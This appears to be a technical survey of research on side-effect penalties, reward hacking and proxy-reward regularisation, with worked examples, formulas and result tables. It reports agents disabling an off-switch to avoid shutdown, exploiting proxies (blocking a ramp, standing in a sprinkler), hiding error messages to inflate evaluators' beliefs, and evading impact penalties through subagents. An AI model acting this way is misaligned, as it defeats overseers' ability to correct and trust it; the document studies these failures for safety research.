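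The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. On another board, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty for this deviation is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain. The agent would lose 30 points by leaving the vase safe, so it does better to put the vase back on the belt, where it soon breaks and the penalty ends. The agent keeps its 50 points either way. Undoing the results of one's own actions to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

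Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, at the step when it earns the reward. After that, if the agent does nothing, the vase stays off the belt in both the real world and the baseline, so there is no difference left to offset.

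The stepwise baseline also has a flaw, because it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. To catch such effects, the designer can add rollouts, using a model of the environment to simulate inaction from the current state and from the baseline state, then comparing the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues give the difference k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. If the futures differ only in that the vase breaks two steps later, the penalty is γ² times the penalty for breaking it at once, or 81% at γ = 0.9.

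### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure. Besides the sushi and vase boards, they used a board where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it sideways and can still move it afterwards. Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it.

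| Baseline | Measure | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Only without discounting and counting losses only | Yes |
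| Inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Sometimes if counting losses only, otherwise no | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first "yes" in the table is an accident. The agent can never return to the sushi board's starting state, so unreachability is always 1 and doesn't affect its behaviour. The exceptions for the inaction baseline result from what the measure counts. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only permanent losses gives it no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset.

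An agent without any penalty already scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi board and 0.98 on the vase board, so only the box board tests whether a penalty solves a problem, while the other two test whether it creates one. The results are also a best case, because the researchers chose the λ with the highest true performance for each penalty and board, using a score that a designer normally doesn't have, and gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

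Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five boards. Their full method, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, passed all five. The version with the starting-state baseline interfered with a moving pallet that was unrelated to its task. The version with the inaction baseline rescued a vase from the belt and then put it back.

One of the five boards has an off-switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. An agent that avoids shutdown has more options than one that is off, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise disabling the switch. Agents penalised only for losses disabled it, both in this experiment and in Krakovna and colleagues' version with the inaction baseline. Counting gains as well prevented this, but it also penalises an agent for improving the world.

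Rollouts also matter for the off-switch. Without them, the penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then acting as well as possible, which includes disabling it a step later. Waiting therefore seems to make almost no difference. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the penalty before scaling is 1 without rollouts and 1/(1 − γ) with them, or 250 at the γ of 0.996 they used in their experiments.

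### When doing nothing is a poor baseline

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway stops steering, the car will probably crash, so the stepwise baseline compares every action with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and point out that an agent on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. The inaction baseline fails in the same way if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

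A designer can replace inaction with a reference policy known to be safe, such as following the road. This is easy in the office building, because the old controller has run it for years. A new task may have no such policy, and Lindner and colleagues note that designing one from expert knowledge is slow and sometimes infeasible.

Their second objection is that some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not cancel the earlier penalty.

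So the stepwise baseline removes both the incentive to close the door and the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt, while the inaction baseline creates both. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the cases by their relation to the task. The agent should close the door because opening it was a means to the goal, but it should leave the vase intact because that was the point of the task. They suggest using a causal graph of the environment to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and keep the agent from offsetting them. This requires having the graph, and they don't know how to extend the idea to tasks without a definite goal state.

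The third objection is that in chaotic environments, where small causes have large effects, almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline. An agent that moves around may change next month's weather. Suppose every ordinary action causes a deviation of 100, a harmful one causes 105, and the task is worth 10 points. The agent acts only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.1, and then the harm adds less than half a point to the penalty. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences of moving computes a larger penalty for it.

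It might help to describe the state more coarsely, or to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions instead of comparing two particular histories. But Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of the second idea. They add that the amount of change is a poor guide to harm in any case. If an agent running a chemical plant is penalized per kilogram of waste, it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste.

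Rollouts have a related weakness, since they assume that the agent acts once and then never acts again. A cooling agent that starts the chiller at midnight, intending to switch it off at four, would be penalized as if the chiller never stopped. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

### Paying for the ability to do future tasks

The door example comes from a second proposal by DeepMind researchers, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). They note that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach one randomly chosen state.

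By itself, this payment brings interference back. Many future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent takes it from the person. The remedy is to run a reference policy, such as doing nothing, in a parallel simulation from the start of the episode. The agent gets credit for a future task only once both it and the simulated reference agent could have completed it. In a deterministic environment, the extra reward comes to

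$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta D\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_i \min\big(\gamma^{n_i},\, \gamma^{n'_i}\big)$$

where n_i is the number of steps that task i would take from the agent's state, n'_i is the number from the reference agent's state, and β is the weight of future tasks. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that.

Suppose a future task would take the reference agent five steps and γ is 0.9. The agent's credit for the task is then at most 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the agent's side effects make the task take eight steps, the credit falls to 0.43. If the agent rearranges the world so that the task takes three steps, the credit stays at 0.59, so it gains nothing by interfering. The sushi is gone from the reference agent's world, so tasks that need it earn no credit.

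Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of the extra reward than the reference policy does. The proof does not cover environments with chance events. They also show that in the deterministic case the extra reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the proposal mainly provides a justification for an existing measure.

The baseline changes the agent's behaviour at the front door. The reference agent has stayed in the house since the start, with the door closed and the vase intact. The travelling agent loses credit if it lets the vase break, so it closes the door. But a baseline that runs from the start also brings back the unwanted kind of offsetting. The proposed remedy, as Lindner and colleagues describe it, is to reward every state in which the task is complete. In the belt example, where an intact vase brings a penalty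 of 2 points a step, the agent would earn more than 2 points for each step that the vase stays safe.

Lindner and colleagues see three costs in this remedy:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore real side effects that persist after the task.
- Many tasks have no moment of completion, because they earn rewards throughout.
- An agent that continues to earn after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

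In the experiments, the exact version of the method with a reference policy caused no interference and no side effects on any board where it could run. On a board with two coins and two movable boxes in the way, agents that earned a bonus for being able to return to the starting state left both boxes stuck, because collecting a coin is irreversible and they had lost the bonus anyway. The tuning was also more realistic than in the earlier paper. The researchers used the largest β at which the exact agent still earned the full task reward, which a designer can check without knowing the true reward.

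With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. A neural network that estimated the future-task values could handle this board, but the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. It also interfered with the sushi in about 5% of episodes. The method needs a reference policy, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of policy to future work, so the motorway problem remains.

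### Side effects through a helper

Because all of these measures focus on the agent, it may be able to get around them by using subagents, which are other agents that it creates or directs. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that subagents can undermine penalties such as attainable utility preservation.

Suppose the cooling agent installs a program that runs the building for it. The program switches the fans off from noon, and the agent does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing always matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty from then on, whatever the program does. A rollout at installation could reveal the coming changes, but only if they affect the quantity that the penalty measures. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could achieve, so if the program keeps that constant, the penalty stays low even though the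 agent and program together can do far more than before.

The inaction baseline is harder to evade in this way, at least with a measure that compares states without considering the agent's abilities. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the program wouldn't exist, so everything the program changes still counts as deviation. But a designer who uses this baseline has to accept the offsetting that comes with it.

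A related criticism applies even without a helper. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. People's options often shrink when the agent's do, as when a vase breaks, but the formulas don't guarantee this. The paper instead makes acceptability to the person affected a constraint on how the agent pursues its own objective.

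### Beyond small gridworlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. SafeLife is also played on a grid, but it has billions of possible states, while the earlier boards had dozens. The method needed only one auxiliary reward function, which a neural network derived from random exploration. Across four tasks, the agent caused 28% to about 75% of the side effects caused by an agent trained without a penalty. In the task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of that agent's side effects and earned 11% more reward.

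The researchers also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state. In some tasks where little changed on its own, this reduced side effects more than their own method did. In the task with random new cells, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, which fits the objection to starting-state baselines. Their method was sensitive to the weight λ. At five times the default weight, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

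Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, returned to small gridworlds to study a conflict between avoiding side effects and helping people. Their agent can rescue a person trapped in a vat only by smashing the vat. In one layout the vat stood on the shortest route, and an agent without a side-effect penalty smashed it, rescuing the person, in 98.7% of the last 100 training episodes. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%, so a penalty on change can evidently prevent rescues as well as accidents. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%.

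The clearest move off the grid is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who apply a penalty of this form to language-model agents. At each step, a strong model proposes or rates several actions, and weaker models, the overseers, score them too. The method picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

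where U is the strong model's rating, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a_0 is a cautious baseline action. The structure is that of attainable utility preservation, but the overseers' opinions replace the calculations of what the agent could still achieve.

The method also adjusts λ while the agent works. With a target violation rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a step with a violation and falls by 0.01 after a clean one, so it settles where about one step in ten is a violation. This avoids having to choose λ in advance, but someone must observe the violations.

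In a text adventure with labels for unethical choices, the unconstrained agent committed violations in 21.5% of steps and scored 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 10.9% and the score was 49.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the score was 55.5, about the same as without constraints. Always taking the baseline action gave no violations and a score of 35.0. In a test on software repair, violation rates also stayed near their targets, but the constrained agent solved fewer problems.

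These results don't settle the argument about baseline states, because the baseline here is an action and the method chooses among actions without training the agent. The guarantee also assumes that the baseline action is safe. The text adventure has no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations in each state, which made the baseline safe by definition. To do the same elsewhere, a designer would need to recognise violations beforehand, and side-effect penalties were meant to make that unnecessary.

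## How good must a proxy be on the reference policy to be worth optimising?

Side-effect penalties keep the proxy reward but lower the agent's total reward when it changes the world. A designer can also ask how much the proxy may differ from the true reward before training on it does harm.

### When no improvement can do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. They call a proxy reward R̃ and a true reward R hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

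$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) < J(\pi', \tilde{R}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, R) > J(\pi', R)$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because ignoring one of three equally valuable rooms can make two sets tie but can't reverse their ranking.

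This proxy also fails if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing, so on average it earns 0.5 points of true reward and 0.33 of proxy reward. Another robot always cleans just the kitchen, which earns 1 point of true reward and no proxy reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, even though it earns half as much true reward.

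The same kind of mixture shows that almost any proxy is hackable. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards, another is worst under both, and a weighted coin chooses between them. For any other policy, the mixture has the same true return at some weight α and the same proxy return at some weight β. If α and β differ, the mixture with a weight halfway between them has a higher return than that policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. (For the kitchen robot, α is 1/3 and β is 0, so the halfway weight is 1/6.) An unhackable proxy must therefore have α = β for every policy, which means it ranks all policies as the true reward does, unless it gives every policy the same return, in which case an agent learns nothing from it. Doubling the true reward preserves the ranking, as does adding potential-based shaping in a task that never ends.

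Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose at random in each state. They also show that considering only policies with nearly the best proxy return doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies, but the policies a neural network can represent vary continuously.

This makes the definition a poor guide for choosing a proxy, since a designer who could write a reward that ranks every policy correctly wouldn't need a proxy. It also counts every misranked pair, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. A policy that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues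 cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### Correlation on the reference policy's behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues ask for much less, only the correlation under the reference policy mentioned earlier. They make it precise with an occupancy measure:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big]$$

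The term 𝟙{…} is 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The occupancy measure is the share of discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair. The shares add up to 1, and the return J(π, R) is the average of R weighted by these shares.

Next, put both rewards on a common scale by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations there:

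$$\tilde{Z} = \frac{\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}, \qquad Z = \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}$$

The proxy is r-correlated if the average of Z̃Z under the reference policy's occupancy measure is r, for some r above 0. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The same agent can therefore count as hacking relative to a good reference policy and as an improvement on a bad one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that the reward it constructs is not hackable.

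In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, the agent drives a few of the cars that merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes and uses the average speed of all cars as the proxy. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving, and under this policy higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

The trained agent stops its car on the ramp permanently. Suppose ten cars would all drive at 50 km/h if everyone merged. If the agent's car blocks two others, three cars stand still, and the remaining seven can drive at 80 km/h on the empty highway. The average speed rises from 50 to 56 km/h, even though the three cars on the ramp never arrive. The correlation was real, but human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so the data used to measure it included almost no such cases.

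A proxy learned from data can also meet the definition. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

Subtracting a baseline can make the correlation impossible to measure, because a correlation requires variation. Suppose the cooling agent's proxy is the power it saves compared with the old controller. Whenever the old controller is running, the saving is zero, so its correlation with comfort is undefined. The designer would have to use the raw meter reading, or let the old controller vary its settings at random.

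### A lower bound on the true improvement

A positive correlation is clearly not enough, since average speed has one. What Laidlaw and colleagues prove is that the correlation limits the damage as long as the agent's occupancy measure stays close to the reference policy's. Their measure of closeness is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

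For example, suppose the reference policy spends 90% of its time in ordinary situations and 10% in unusual ones. An agent that spends 40% of its time in the unusual ones has a divergence of 0.3²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.1 = 1. If it spends all its time there, the divergence is 9. (This assumes that the agent keeps the same mix of states and actions within each group.)

Let g be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. Then

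$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

At a correlation of 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. An agent with a proxy gain of 0.9 at a divergence of 1 is guaranteed a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6√1)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. For an agent with a larger proxy gain of 1.5 at a divergence of 9, the lower bound is (1.5 − 0.6√9)/0.8 = −0.375, so it may do worse than the reference policy.

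The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward, rZ, and an error, Z̃ − rZ. Under the reference policy, the error has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². An agent can raise the average error by spending more time where the proxy exceeds rZ, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this increase to √(1 − r²) · √χ². The rest of the proxy gain must come from rZ, and dividing that remainder by r gives the true gain.

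The same inequality shows that g itself can't exceed √χ². The agent reaches this maximum if it shifts its time towards each state and action in proportion to how far the proxy reward there is above average. So the guarantee is positive only if the agent obtains more than a share √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the reference policy:

| Correlation r | Share of the largest possible proxy gain needed | Largest possible guarantee at a divergence of 1 |
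|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.72 |

The agent with a gain of 0.9 obtained 90% of the possible gain of 1, well above 60%. The agent with a gain of 1.5 obtained 50% of the possible 3, which is below 60%. No correlation is therefore high enough by itself to make a proxy worth optimising. A weak proxy can be worth optimising if nearly all of the change in behaviour goes into raising it, and a fairly strong one may not be if the agent's behaviour changes a lot for little gain.

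Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound to

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

For the two agents above, this gives about +0.46 and −0.36. The tighter bound is positive in the same cases as the original, so the middle column of the table doesn't change. Liu and colleagues derive it as the worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy, so an agent whose bound is −0.36 would lose that much under one of those rewards.

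Multiplying Laidlaw and colleagues' bound by constants turns it into a training objective:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \| \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This is an anchor of the kind described at the start, with a reason for the choice of distance and a formula for the size of the penalty. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty, and the penalty grows as the correlation falls.

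### Why the penalty is on occupancy and not on actions

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give to actions in the same state. In longer tasks, small differences in action can add up to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with an agent that doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and whose proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its action probabilities were close. But the shortfall accumulated, and the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

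They also prove that for any penalty on action probabilities from a broad family, which includes KL and chi-squared, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward. In their construction, the reference policy has a small probability at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, from which it cannot return. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% probability of leaving, a policy that starts in the good state spends about 50% of its discounted time there. Doubling the probability to 2% reduces this to 34%, although the KL divergence between the action probabilities in that state is only 0.004. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, this change increases the agent's proxy return.

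The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, because the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model can't influence which states occur. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use.

Their other change is from KL to chi-squared divergence, which penalises the agent much more heavily for favouring situations that are very rare under the reference policy. Suppose the agent spends all its time in situations that make up one thousandth of the reference policy's time. The KL divergence is 6.9, and the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 32. If the situations make up only one millionth, the KL divergence doubles to 13.8, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence rises to 1,000. In language models, a weak penalty on such rare outputs can allow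 nonsensical text that happens to score well.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Nobody can list the occupancy of every state in a realistic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output d(s, a) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1 + e^{-d(s,a)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1 + e^{d(s,a)})\big]$$

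At the minimum, e^d equals the ratio μ_π/μ_ref. If a situation is four times as common in the agent's data as in the reference policy's, the best estimate of the odds that an example of it came from the agent is 4 to 1, so e^d is 4. Averaging e^d − 1 over the agent's data gives the chi-squared divergence. In the earlier example, the ratios are 2/3 for ordinary situations and 4 for unusual ones, so the average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 1, as before.

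The full method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), repeats a short cycle. It collects runs from both policies, trains the discriminator, and replaces each proxy reward with

$$R'(s,a) = \tilde{R}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\big(e^{d(s,a)} - 1\big)$$

before updating the agent with an ordinary policy gradient method. In the example, the agent loses 3λ in each unusual situation and gains λ/3 in each ordinary one. The penalty on a situation grows as the agent visits it more often, so the discriminator has to keep up with the agent. Because e^d can become enormous, the researchers also cap this term. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training.

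### The five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, each with a proxy that agents were known to exploit or could easily exploit.

| Environment | Agent's task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drive a few of the merging cars | Measures average speed, not commute time | Imitates a model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Set the level of lockdown | Leaves out political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
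| Glucose | Dose insulin | Prioritises the cost of insulin over health risk | Imitates a controller tuned for the simulator |
| Language model | Answer prompts | Uses a 70-million-parameter reward model, where the "true" one has 8 billion parameters | The model before reinforcement learning |
| Tomatoes | Water plants on a small grid | Pays for standing in a sprinkler, where all plants look watered | Trained on the true reward, then made to act at random 10% of the time |

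In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at each method's best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
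| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
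| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy that the theory recommends, every agent that could use it did better than its reference policy. This penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. Penalties on actions did not really improve results in the pandemic and glucose simulations, which fits the argument that small differences in actions add up.

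The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared did better in all four environments when the penalty covered states and actions together. When the penalty covered states alone, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic environments, although KL's traffic results varied greatly between runs. The complete results for the tomato grid include KL scores of 7.62 and 7.32, which are slightly higher than those in the main table but still well below 9.

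For the language model, a separate model compared the trained agent's answers with the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL, which is a small difference. However, the worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%. The researchers didn't train an agent on the "true" reward here because they found that an agent could hack that too. (Nor is training on the true reward a strict ceiling elsewhere, since two of the penalised agents beat it on the tomato grid.)

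### What the bound does not guarantee

The objective requires r, which a designer can't calculate without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, but Liu and colleagues object that no designer could do this in practice. The choice of weight matters, since in traffic a quarter of the best weight gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

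A designer could estimate r by carefully judging a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, for example by asking people in the office about comfort for a few weeks and comparing their answers with the meter readings. An estimate that is too high makes the penalty too weak. The most cautious choice is λ = σ_R̃, which is large enough for any positive correlation. But since g never exceeds √χ², no policy can then score higher than the reference policy, so an exact optimiser need not move away from it.

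The experiments at this cautious weight suggest that ORPO only approximates the theory. On the tomato grid, agents with the state-action penalty scored 7.99, far above the reference policy's 5.86. In the glucose simulation, they scored −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. Exact optimisation would have prevented this drop. One likely cause is error in the estimated divergence. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO updates its discriminator too little in each cycle, so agents still visited states and actions that the reference policy never reaches. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits considerably.

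They also trained agents directly on the worst case over all rewards with a given correlation r, and chose r without using the true reward. In the same five environments, these agents had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst case is not very surprising, since their method maximises it.

Even with a known r and a perfect estimate of the divergence, the agent may not improve. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but no policy has a positive guarantee. In the simpler of their constructions, much of the proxy's variation comes from starting conditions that the agent can't influence. Similarly, the weather in the cooling example moves the meter so much that everything the agent can save may amount to a small fraction of a standard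 deviation. For every r, they also construct an environment in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy under the true reward, so the correlation alone doesn't determine whether maximising the bound will help.

The bound also covers only agents that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. If the agent takes an action in a state where the reference policy never takes it, the divergence is infinite. An old controller with fixed rules always does the same thing in the same state, so this would exclude every new chiller setting, good or bad. If the rewards depend only on the state, the designer can compare state occupancy instead, which allows new actions that lead to familiar temperatures. (Staying close can fail in other ways too, which the next section takes up.)

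### When the evaluator sees only part of the result

Estimating r assumes that somebody can recognise true reward on inspection. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when human evaluators see only part of what an agent did. It also uses a reference policy, to define when an agent inflates its evaluators' beliefs.

In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who sees a clean log doesn't know whether the agent left the system alone or hid a failure. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0, and the evaluator thinks a clean log means an untouched system 80% of the time. The evaluator then rates a hidden failure at −1 and a visible one at −5. Training on the evaluator's judgements teaches the agent to hide error messages.

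Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the actual return, or zero if it does not. Here it is 4 for the hidden failure and 0 for the visible one. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher. Lang and colleagues prove that if the state fully determines the evaluator's observations, an agent that maximises apparent return without being truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, give up true reward to make a better impression (for instance by cluttering the log with needless detail), or both.

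Lang and colleagues' reference policy in this result is the truly optimal one, which no designer has, so a designer can use it only to reason about what training on incomplete observations will reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policy already exists and can supply data during training, so a designer can penalise distance from it.

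## When is staying close to the reference policy not enough?

A penalty on distance from the reference policy protects the designer only if bad behaviour is far from that policy, and by some measures bad behaviour can be very close to it. The reference policy may also be a poor copy of the policy the designer trusts, or it may be bad at the task.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Suppose a reward model gives nearly all of a chatbot's answers scores between −3 and 3, but mistakenly gives 1,000 points to one strange string of text. The reference policy writes this string once in a billion answers. An agent that writes it in 1% of its answers, and otherwise answers like the reference policy, raises its average score by about 10.

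If an agent moves a share α of its answers to an output with a much smaller reference probability p, the two divergences are roughly

$$\text{KL} \approx \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha), \qquad \chi^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{p}$$

For the strange string, the KL divergence is 0.161 − 0.010, or about 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). A KL penalty would have to exceed 66 points per nat to outweigh the reward gained from the string. At that rate, the penalty for doubling the frequency of a good kind of answer from 10% to 20% would be 2.9 points, more than the improvement could add at ordinary scores.

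The chi-squared divergence is 100,000. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses its square root, about 316. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy whose standard deviation is 1, the penalty would be about 190 points, compared with a gain of 10, so the agent would not make the move.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the problem. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average by 10 with a single rare output. The reference policy assigns an output with score s a probability of 1/s³ in the heavy-tailed case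 and e^(−s) in the light-tailed case.

| Score of the output | Share of answers needed | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 10.0 |

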